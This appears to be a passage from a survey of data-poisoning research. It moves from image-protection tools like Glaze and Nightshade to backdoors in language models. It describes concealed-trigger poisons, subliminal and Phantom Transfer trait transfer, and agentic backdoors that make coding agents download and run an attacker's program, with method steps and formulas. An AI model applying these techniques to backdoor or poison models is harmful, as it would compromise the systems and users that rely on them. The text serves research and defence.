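In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected works by each of ten artists and generated images for ten prompts. Crowd workers compared these with images from a model fine-tuned on unprotected works. If a protection had no effect, the workers should have preferred the images from each model about half the time.

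Raters preferred the imitations made from Glaze-protected works 30 percent of the time, even before Hönig and colleagues tried to get around the protection. Glaze's original evaluation implied a figure of at most 10 percent. Hönig's team thinks the difference came from small changes in the fine-tuning script, which artists can't control.

The researchers then cleaned the images with freely available tools before training. With the best single method, the median across artists rose above 40 percent for all three protections. That method worked about equally well for historical and contemporary artists.

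When the forger could choose the best of four methods for each image, the results for most artists protected by Glaze were about as good as those from unprotected art. But the forger had four attempts with protected art and only one with unprotected art. If Glaze had no effect, the best of four should win well over half the time, so Glaze may still have made imitation somewhat harder. The crowd workers also weren't artists, because most artists the researchers contacted were reluctant to take part.

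### Detecting and removing the alterations

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognize and remove protective alterations. Like the trainer who adapted to Fawkes, they made their own examples with the public tools. LightShed detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones, and a single model could recognize alterations from several tools. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this to the alterations being more regular than the images they protect.

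If a trainer discarded every image that LightShed flagged, only 2 in 10,000 Nightshade images would reach the training set, so attackers would have to post about 500,000 images to get 100 in. Discarding the images would suit artists who only want to keep their work out of training. But if the trainer removes the alterations instead, it can still train on the art.

### The toolmakers' replies

Replying to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team argued that imperfect protection is still useful, as it is with spam filters and antivirus software. It also found that removing the alterations often damages the art, especially faces and detailed textures, which leaves the forger less of the style to copy. Flat, smooth styles are more vulnerable. The team released Glaze 2.1 to resist the new method and expects artists to protect their images again as the tool improves.

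Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust a weak tool will publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. An artist who would otherwise post nothing could be worse off, but one who has to advertise online anyway loses little by using an imperfect tool. In a survey by Shan, Cryan and colleagues, over 95 percent of artists posted their work online, and 53 percent of those had reduced or expected to reduce what they posted.

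Shan, Ding and colleagues defend Nightshade as a deterrent to scrapers that ignore requests not to collect images. Nanda (2026) reports in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* that such scrapers targeted Cara, a platform for artists, three times in August 2026 despite its "NoAI" tags. A developer who fears Nightshade has to pay for filtering or risk a damaged model, so the poison can raise costs even if it rarely works. A cheap, reliable detector would weaken this deterrent.

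Collective use could also help, because a single artist can't easily post thousands of poisons but many artists can target the same concept. When Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts at once, the model could no longer generate meaningful images of anything. For faces, *FoggySight* (2020) proposes that people alter photos to protect one another. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues object that a trainer could ignore all photos posted since the first such tools appeared and match new photos against older ones.

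### Images already online

The trainer's second strategy most weakens the protection of images that are already online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested people who had protected half their photos with Fawkes 0.3 and half with version 1.0. The Celeb1M model misidentified them only 6 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when all the photos had the newer protection. A single uncloaked photo could also greatly weaken the protection.

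Artists can replace the images on their own pages, but not the copies that others have already downloaded. Hönig and colleagues' most successful methods for bypassing the protections used only techniques that existed before the protections came out, so forgers could have used them from the start. Artists may still have one advantage over people protecting their faces, because an artist's style can change. More than 81 percent of the artists in the Glaze survey said their style had changed, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their old styles.

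### Images published now

An artist posting new work can use the latest tool, but there is little evidence on how well it protects against current generators. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that ordinary image generators, including FLUX, could remove several kinds of protection. In one comparison, this worked better than a specialized removal method. These experiments test whether a newer generator can clean a protected image, not whether it would learn the style if someone trained it on the image as posted.

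The Glaze team says that its tool is not a permanent solution and has little or no effect on styles that generators such as SDXL or SD3 already know. The team's list of known attacks does not include LightShed. When the team announced Glaze 2.2, it mentioned support for new Nvidia graphics cards but not for newer image generators.

Some newer protections are meant to survive attempts to remove them. *BlurGuard* (2025) adjusts its alteration to each region of an image and blurs the alteration so that it blends in better. The tests allowed the opponent to try several removal methods and keep the best result, which is more demanding than testing each method separately. But BlurGuard protects images from AI editing, not from use as training data, and later removal methods could still defeat it.

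### Trainers who do not look for poisons

Protective poisons are most likely to work against a trainer who takes no precautions and uses a model similar to the surrogate. Fawkes 1.0 worked every time against its own surrogate. Many hobbyists who copied art styles in 2023 used Stable Diffusion, the generator Glaze was designed around. Even with Stable Diffusion, a different fine-tuning script weakened Glaze's protection, although the 30 percent result suggests the protection still had some effect.

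A large image generator trained from scratch is harder to poison with Nightshade, even without a filter, because its training data contains so many clean images of each concept. Updating an existing model with a small set of scraped images is riskier for the company. In either case, the company can keep the images and clean them before training its next model.

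## Transfer of language model poisons across model families and training recipes

Many language model poisons don't have to be computed on a particular model. The attacker writes out the desired behavior, and any model that learns the text learns the behavior. Protective alterations to images, by contrast, often fail on a new model because the person who made them had to compute them on an older one.

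In pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. If a poison consists of a trigger followed by the answer the attacker wants, the model can only lower its loss on that answer by making it more likely after the trigger. This holds for any architecture, tokenizer or optimizer, so the attacker needs no surrogate model.

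The attacker still has to get enough poisons into the training data, and anyone who searches for the trigger or the answer can easily find readable poisons.

### Hiding the trigger with gradients

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, tried to remove this weakness. They wanted a film-review classifier to give a positive rating to any sentence that names a chosen film. A readable poison would be a negative sentence that names the film but is labeled "positive", whereas their concealed poisons never mention the film.

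1. The attacker starts with a readable poison.
2. The attacker simulates one training step on a surrogate, much as in MetaPoison, and computes how the poison affects the attacker's loss.
3. The attacker replaces one token. If e is the vector that represents the current token, e′ the vector of a possible replacement and g the gradient of the attacker's loss at that position, the swap changes the loss by about (e′ − e) · g. The attacker uses this to score every token in the vocabulary.
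4. The attacker repeats this until no token from the film's title is left.

The attacker averages the gradient over surrogates with different seeds that stopped training at different points. With 50 poisons added to 67,439 training examples, the readable version succeeded every time and the concealed version 49 percent of the time. In another test, the attacker tried to make a language model write negative text about a brand of phone, and with 150 concealed poisons, nearly 20 percent of its output was negative. Wallace and colleagues tested only victims that differed from the surrogates in their seeds. They argued that an attacker could probably guess the architecture.

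*Winter Soldier* uses gradient matching to help dataset owners detect whether someone has trained a model on their data. The owner invents a secret prompt and response, leaves both out of the dataset, and searches for other text whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the secret response. Because tokens can't change gradually, the method treats each position as a weighted blend of tokens, adjusts the weights, and then picks real tokens according to them.

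The owner needs the victim's tokenizer, because another tokenizer would split the same characters into different tokens with different gradients. *Winter Soldier* assumes that the owner also knows the architecture, but tests surrogates that differ in size from the victim. Against a victim with 135 million parameters, poisons from surrogates with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters gave p-values of 8 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹¹, respectively. The p-value here is the chance that an unpoisoned model would do as well.

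The test used four secrets with one-token responses and a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens. The three p-values match the chances that an unpoisoned model would rank at least one, two or three of the four responses among its top ten guesses. The largest surrogate therefore succeeded with only two more secrets than the smallest, which is too few to show that larger surrogates are generally better.

A standard text quality filter also rejected all of the poisons. Putting the secret directly into the data worked better than gradient matching, just as readable poisons worked better for Wallace and colleagues.

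### About 250 documents for one behavior

An attacker who posts text online usually doesn't know how large the victim's dataset will be. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, suggests that this may matter less than it seems. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, the largest on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

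Each poison was the beginning of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger and a run of random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Such a backdoor could make a system useless on inputs containing the trigger, but it would not make it do anything more specific.

Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model.

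The number of poisons mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the researchers continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

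The fine-tuning test somewhat favored the attacker. The added clean data consisted of harmless instructions, and the number of examples in which the model refused a harmful request always equaled the number of poisons. The test therefore doesn't show whether a fixed number of poisons would still work if the victim added many more refusals.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Text can also pass on a trait that it doesn't mention. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the usual experiment, which Cloud et al. introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction but often starts to name the cat as its favorite animal.

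An attacker could hide a poison in a teacher model's answers to unrelated prompts, but this works poorly unless the teacher and the victim share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the method with a skill instead of a preference. The teacher, a Qwen model trained to count letters, wrote answers to general instructions, and student models were trained on those answers. A student with the same base model reached 59.8 percent accuracy at counting letters, up from about 27 percent. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9 percent.

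In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which similarities between teacher and student models matter for subliminal learning. They used small models whose developers had released versions trained with different starting weights or data orders. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

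| Teacher and student | Runs that succeeded | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

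Poisons transfer only weakly between different models. The medians overstate this transfer because they exclude the runs that failed.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary instruction data, and the trait then passed between model families. They instructed a teacher model, Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to feel positively about a target such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. The teacher then gave short answers to up to 52,000 general prompts, such as a request to explain a technical term.

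The researchers removed every answer that matched one of about 100 text patterns related to the target. Another language model then checked each remaining answer three times, and the researchers dropped any answer in which at least one check found a trace of the sentiment. To measure success, they asked the student 50 versions of a question about its favorite president, religion and so on, and counted how often it named the target.

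The attack worked for nearly all combinations of the two teachers, four students and four targets. One exception was a pro-Stalin dataset written by GPT-4.1, perhaps because that model did not adopt the attitude. The researchers later trained three more students on 20,000 answers from Gemma-3-12B. Students trained on clean data never named the targets.

| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
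|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

An attacker would have trouble predicting these results. Qwen was the most affected student for one target and the least affected for the other. Gemma-4 comes from the same developer as the teacher, yet it was the least affected by the Reagan data.

All the main datasets were fully poisoned, which few outside attackers could achieve. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. In the best case, 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts led the student to name Catholicism more than half the time. However, their blog post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reports that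 such answers had no effect when half the dataset was clean. An attacker who supplies a small part of a fine-tuning dataset would therefore probably fail with this method.

### When the number matters and when the share does

Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisons, while Draganov and colleagues found that it depends on their share of the training data. A reader's comment on the blog post offers a plausible explanation. The gibberish backdoor uses a rare trigger that doesn't appear in the clean data, so clean examples don't teach the model to respond to it differently. Phantom Transfer changes the model's general attitude, and every clean example partly reverses that change.

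A simplified model shows the difference. Suppose that k poisons show a behavior, n clean examples don't, and the model shows it with probability q. The training loss is

−k log q − n log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = k/(k + n). With 2,000 poisons and 3,000 clean examples, q is 0.4, and doubling both numbers doesn't change it.

Now suppose the poisons teach the model to produce the behavior only when a trigger is present, and the model has a weight v that affects its output only in that case. The gradient of v is zero on every clean example, so only the poisons change v. Its final value depends on how many poisons the model trains on, regardless of how much clean text comes between them.

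In a real network, the same weights process the trigger and ordinary text, so clean data has some effect on the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

### Shared weights or leftover meaning

One explanation of subliminal learning is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Tang and colleagues summarize the theory behind it, and a short calculation gives the main idea. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + εΔ, where ε is small. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training prompts change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

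ηε JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this step with the teacher's change Δ is ηε‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any prompts, even lists of numbers, therefore moves the student toward the teacher's change or at right angles to it. If the student starts from different weights and has a different matrix K, the dot product becomes ηε(KΔ) · (JΔ), which can be negative.

This calculation assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, but in many experiments the teacher has only received an instruction and has the same weights as the student. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal features, and that the student learns to add a similar vector itself. Part of the vector is specific to one model, which would explain why the effect is weaker in other models.

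Neither explanation fits Phantom Transfer well, because it also works between model families. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models trained on human text learn similar associations between certain wording and a positive view of a target. Critics of the attack raised a simpler objection, that the filters had left some meaning in the data. For example, the pro-Stalin answers often mentioned "forging ahead" and crushing dissent.

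Draganov and colleagues replied with stricter tests. They told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what the target was, and had it remove suspicious answers. They also had a model reword every answer. The figures below are for poisons from Gemma-3. The first results column is for a dataset with a random tenth of the answers removed.

| Student and target | Random removal | Informed filter | Rewording |
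|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

They describe the reductions as marginal, which is fair for the filter. But rewording cut attack success by half or more in four of the eight cases, so the poison's effect seems to depend at least partly on the wording.

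The filter's failure doesn't rule out leftover meaning either, because the filter checks one answer at a time. Suppose a certain kind of phrase appears in 10 percent of normal answers and 11 percent of poisoned ones. No single answer would look suspicious, but in 20,000 answers the phrase would appear about 2,200 times instead of 2,000, a difference of nearly five standard deviations. A student trained on the whole dataset could learn from such a pattern.

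Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell clean answers from those written for each of the four targets. It was right about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, so individual answers contain a faint signal. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models and people can often identify the preference by reading the data. They consider their results consistent with the explanation that Phantom Transfer works across families because some meaning remains in the data.

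The evidence therefore suggests that Phantom Transfer works through meaning left after filtering, and that strong transfer through numbers depends on a close match between models. Draganov and colleagues also created the sentiment by adding a vector to the teacher's internal features instead of giving it an instruction. The resulting answers expressed the sentiment openly, yet in most settings they affected students less than the filtered answers did. This result is still puzzling, but the comparison isn't exact because this teacher was Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model than the usual ones.

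### Adapters, full fine-tuning and system prompts

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends strongly on how the victim is fine-tuned. It was strongest with LoRA adapters of a middle rank (the rank is the number of directions in which the adapter can change each weight matrix) and disappeared when fine-tuning updated all the victim's weights. They concluded that LoRA causes subliminal learning.

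Feng and colleagues disagree about the cause. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the middle peak disappeared, and the effect was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student.

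They attribute this to regularization in general, because penalizing large weight changes also strengthened the effect in high-rank adapters. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the trait, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues saw transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model. LoRA isn't necessary for transfer, but it makes a victim model more vulnerable to this kind of poison. Feng and colleagues always report results at the learning rate that transferred the trait best, so a typical victim may be less affected.

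In Phantom Transfer, adapters of every rank passed on the sentiment more strongly than full fine-tuning did. Feng and colleagues saw the same general pattern in a method for poisoning preference data. The attacker writes nothing but selects pairs of answers from an existing dataset. Each pair has a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻ to a prompt p. With s as an instruction that describes the wanted trait, the attacker computes

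w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

where π is the probability the attacker's model gives an answer. If r⁺ is twice as likely as r⁻ without the instruction and three times as likely with it, w is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The attacker keeps the pairs with the highest scores. The victim then trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. DPO has a setting that keeps the model close to its starting point, and a stricter setting made this attack work better.

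The victim's system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, can also determine whether a trait appears. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt when they fine-tuned a student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student named the wolf 50 percent of the time when tested with the same prompt, but 13 percent of the time with no system prompt, close to the 9 percent for an untrained student. An attacker who relies on subliminal learning would therefore also have to guess how the victim will use the model.

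### Whether pretraining poisons survive later training

A poisoner who posts text online usually reaches only the pretraining data. The developer then trains the model further on more carefully chosen data, which might remove the planted behavior. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it does, but *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) had found that a gibberish backdoor survived both fine-tuning on example answers and DPO when 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned.

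In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behavior. They built agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands. The planted behavior was to write a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website.

The attacker could add text to the pretraining data but knew nothing about the architecture, tokenizer, clean data or later training. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1 percent poison. They then fine-tuned each model on example answers, applied DPO and finished with reinforcement learning on computer tasks that a program could check. All the later data was clean, and every stage updated all the weights.

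The two triggers compared were a string of rare characters and any file path containing a certain company's name. The attacker would have to place the string in something the agent reads, whereas the file path could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. The table gives success after the last stage.

| Model size | Company path, any of 32 attempts | Company path, one attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
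|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7 percent figure, which news reports repeated in November 2026, is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure is appropriate because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times. But repeated attempts on one prompt don't represent 32 different users well. If every attempt with the rare string had an independent 1.8 percent chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed for about 44 percent of prompts. The observed share was 10.5 percent, so the successes were concentrated in a few prompts.

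Later training hardly weakened the company-path backdoor in the largest model. Its single-attempt success rate was 48.7 percent after fine-tuning, 48.3 percent after DPO and 50.9 percent after reinforcement learning. It also worked on paths that were not in the poisons, so the attacker wouldn't have to guess a user's exact files. The agents almost never wrote the command when the trigger was absent.

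In the middle-sized model, success in 32 attempts ranged from 24 to 84 percent depending on the seed. Models of every size trained on the same amount of text, so the increase with size isn't due to a different number or share of poisons. The larger models learned or kept the rule better.

The form of the text mattered even more. The successful poisons were documents, such as technical notes, that stated the rule as a description of how a system should work. When the poisons imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, the success rate with the company path in the largest model fell from 92.7 to 3.2 percent. The attacker didn't know the victim's chat format, so the imitations used other formats. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chats easily overwrite an imitated pattern but don't correct a stated fact. So an attacker who needs no knowledge of the model may still have to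 find a form of text that works.

This attack also needed far more text than the gibberish backdoor, since a share of 0.1 percent was about 500,000 documents and the gibberish backdoor took 250. When the trigger was the rare string, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents lowered the attack's success in 32 attempts on the largest model from 20 to 1.4 percent. Those runs used one seed, and the researchers didn't test the more effective company-path trigger with fewer documents.

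### Preference training that does remove a backdoor

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result for a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Their trigger made Llama-3 and Qwen3 models comply with harmful requests. They poisoned about 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal (2 percent), and the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Success fell to nearly zero after either clean DPO or clean PPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate reward model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers.

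These results probably differ from Hu and colleagues' partly because the planted behaviors differ. The clean preference data here trained the model to handle harmful requests safely, which directly opposes the planted behavior. Hu and colleagues used similar safety data for DPO, but it had little to do with file paths or downloads. They also planted their backdoor with many more poisons and at an earlier stage, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the cause.

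Even in the study by Sanderson and colleagues, clean training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. Poisoning 5 percent of the preference data for PPO had little effect on a model with clean fine-tuning data, but it revived the backdoor in a model whose fine-tuning data was also poisoned. With DPO, an attacker who poisoned only the preference data had to poison 2 percent of it to succeed completely. If 0.5 percent of the refusal examples were also poisoned, poisoning 1 percent of the preference data or less was enough for nearly complete success.

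## What full-knowledge success rates say about practical risk

Many published success rates for optimized poisons come from tests in which the attacker knows the victim's data, architecture and training recipe. Few real attackers know that much, so a high success rate in such a test doesn't show how likely the attack is to work in practice.

### The argument that they overstate the risk

A real attack succeeds only if the victim collects the poisons and doesn't filter them out, the attacker's surrogate model responds to them much as the victim's model does, and the target looks roughly as the attacker expected. Tests with full knowledge assume that most of these conditions hold. A real attacker may also get only one attempt, and an attack that appears to work on the surrogate may still fail on the victim's model.

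In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access. Only 1.8 percent said outsiders could access all of the training data, weights, inputs and outputs. Nearly 72 percent said outsiders had no access to the training data. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. However, an attacker can know things the company never revealed. About 48 percent of participants fine-tuned models made by others, and an attacker may be able to download the same models.

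In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85 percent of the time when the attacker had the victim's feature extractor and 8.5 percent when the attacker had a different one. If the attacker has an even chance of guessing the extractor, the expected success rate is

0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 8.5% = 46.75%

or about 47 percent. If there is also only an even chance that the victim collects the poisons, it falls to about 23 percent. These even chances are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With ten equally likely extractors, the attacker would succeed about 16 percent of the time even if the victim collected every poison.

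More attempts help less than this average suggests, because a wrong guess about the extractor affects all of them. Suppose the attacker tries five different targets on the same victim and needs only one success. At least one attempt almost certainly works if the attacker guessed the right extractor, but the chance falls to 1 − 0.915⁵, or 36 percent, if the guess was wrong. The overall chance is therefore about 68 percent, compared with 96 percent for five independent attempts that each have a 47 percent chance.

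Some attackers get several attempts because their targets frequently retrain models on fresh data. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) describes companies that do this. These companies also check the new data for anomalies and compare each retrained model with a baseline before using it. The data check might catch some poisons, but the comparison is unlikely to reveal a targeted attack that leaves overall accuracy unchanged.

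### Why researchers assume full knowledge anyway

Full knowledge is a sensible assumption for testing a defense, because a defense that works only when the attacker doesn't know about it can fail once the attacker finds out. Mixup, for example, gave much less protection against gradient matching when the attacker had planned for it.

Secret details of the training setup also leak when employees change jobs or companies publish papers and code, and outsiders can guess common choices. In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The closest thing to a key in model training is the random seed, because the victim can draw a new one after collecting the data. But the seed gives limited protection, since many poisons work across seeds.

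*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) criticizes unrealistic assumptions in research on attacks but agrees that researchers may test attackers with perfect knowledge. It adds that security tests cost money, so a company can reasonably deal with more common threats first. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues defend protections that work only against poorly informed attackers, arguing that such attackers are more common.

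A full-knowledge result is an upper estimate of practical risk only if the attack uses that knowledge well. Feature-matching attacks failed against newly trained models, but gradient matching usually succeeded under the same conditions, so the failures did not show that those models were safe. Transferred poisons have also sometimes done more damage than white-box poisons to the same victim model.

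The argument that full-knowledge success rates overstate practical risk is weakest for attacks that need little knowledge, such as a patch with a wrong label or the 250 documents that caused language models to write gibberish. The risk from these attacks depends mainly on whether the attacker can get enough poisons into the training data. Grosse and colleagues found that the attacks in 13 of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier survey altered 10 to 30 percent of the data. Among their own participants, 30 percent used no public data, and another 20 percent took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. An outsider would normally control only a small part of that public data.

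### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, revised in September 2026, studies attackers who know the clean data, the architecture and the training procedure. In its test on airplane photos, gradient matching succeeded 78.94 percent of the time on average. The researchers tested each of the 900 combinations of photo and wrong label on eight newly trained models. The attack worked in all eight runs for 58.67 percent of the combinations, but less than 40 percent of the time for 17.44 percent of them. Eight successes in eight runs don't prove that an attack always works, since an attack with a true success rate of 90 percent would succeed in all eight runs 43 percent of the time.

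The researchers propose four ways to predict how hard a target is to poison without carrying out an attack.

| Measure | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic prediction accuracy | How often models classify the target correctly during clean training | Many training runs on clean data, and the true label |
| Dominant prediction score | How often those models give the target its most common label | Many training runs on clean data |
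| Poisoning distance δ | The smallest single gradient step that produces the wrong label | A clean model's weights |
| Budget bound τ | The lowest share of poisons that could keep the weights where that step leads | A clean model's weights and the clean data |

For CIFAR-10, the researchers computed ergodic prediction accuracy from 100 training runs of 40 epochs each, which gave 4,000 predictions per image. If the predictions for an image keep changing, it probably lies near a boundary between classes, and a few poisons may be enough to move it into another class.

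The budget bound starts from the weights θ′ that the gradient step produces. Further training on clean data would pull the weights away from θ′, so the poisons have to cancel that pull. Let g be the average gradient on the clean data at θ′ and c the number of classes. Then

τ = max(θ′ · g / W((c − 1)/e), 0)

The denominator limits how much of the pull each poison can cancel. W is Lambert's W function, where W(z) is the number v for which v·eᵛ = z. With ten classes, the denominator is about 1.1, so if θ′ · g is 0.0022, poisons must make up at least 0.2 percent of the data. The underlying theorem is for linear models, so for neural networks τ is more useful for ranking targets than as an exact minimum.

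To test the measures, the researchers took the 50 most and 50 least consistently classified images from each CIFAR-10 class and ran 72,000 attacks. For airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28 percent of the time on the most consistently classified images and 93.83 percent of the time on the least consistently classified ones.

Part of this gap may not be due to poisoning. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label, the clean model already gave the attacker's label. The researchers excluded these combinations only when they tested δ and τ. Most of these combinations probably involve the inconsistent images, which would inflate the success rate for that group.

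A test with a frozen feature extractor avoided this problem because clean models classified every target correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8 percent of the consistent targets and 94.7 percent of the inconsistent ones. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2 and 28.4 percent, respectively.

A trained model's confidence is a poor substitute for these measures. In one test of airplanes mislabeled as birds, the attack succeeded 47 percent of the time on the images with the highest ergodic prediction accuracy and 91 percent of the time on images with somewhat lower accuracy, but the model's average confidence was above 99 percent for both groups.

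The measures work better for extreme cases than for ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between ergodic prediction accuracy and attack success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching. The measure failed on TinyImageNet. For one wrong label, gradient matching succeeded 66 percent of the time on the images predicted to be hardest to attack and 25 percent of the time on those predicted to be easiest. The researchers suggest that the models had not learned the data well enough because each class had only 500 images.

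The poisoning distance and the budget bound also indicate which wrong label is easiest to produce. Each measure correctly ranked the easiest and hardest wrong labels for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

### Attackers who can choose their target

An attacker who wants one particular suitcase to pass a scanner can't choose the target or the label. If the airplane results are typical, the attack may be almost certain to work or very likely to fail, and the 79 percent success rate is a poor estimate in either case.

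Someone who only wants to embarrass a company can pick any image the model might misclassify. Computing the poisoning distance for all nine wrong labels takes about 1.3 seconds per image, so an attacker with a clean model's weights could check 10,000 images in under four hours. The study calculates the distances on models trained like the victim, so an attacker with a different surrogate might pick worse targets.

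The study recommends reporting attack success on the hardest targets, which it calls a worst-case evaluation. These targets are the worst case for the attacker, but if the attacker can choose the target, the defender's worst case is the easiest one.

### Tests on a commercial training service

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20 percent included experiments on real machine learning systems. The 2020 tests on Google's Cloud AutoML are therefore useful, although they were small.

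Huang and colleagues' success rate of more than 15 percent means that at least four of their 20 models gave the attacker's label. The attack had succeeded 72 percent of the time on a ResNet20, the architecture used to craft the poisons, but with 1 percent of the data poisoned instead of 0.5 percent, so the unfamiliar service does not account for all of the drop.

In the ImageNet test by Geiping and colleagues, one of five models ranked the attacker's label first. If the runs were independent, one success in five would be compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 72 percent, and four successes in 20 would be compatible with a rate from about 6 to 44 percent. All five ImageNet models had the same target and the same poisons, so the test gives little evidence about other targets.

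Hiding the architecture and recipe didn't fully protect the service, but the attacker in both tests still had the clean data and the exact target image, and could be sure that every poison would reach the training set. The success rates could be lower for an outsider who has to post images online and wait for someone to collect them.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers use the cheapest method that works. Their evidence comes from evasion rather than poisoning. They examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real companies' sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not classify 9,174 pages with confidence. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that might have been designed to evade it.

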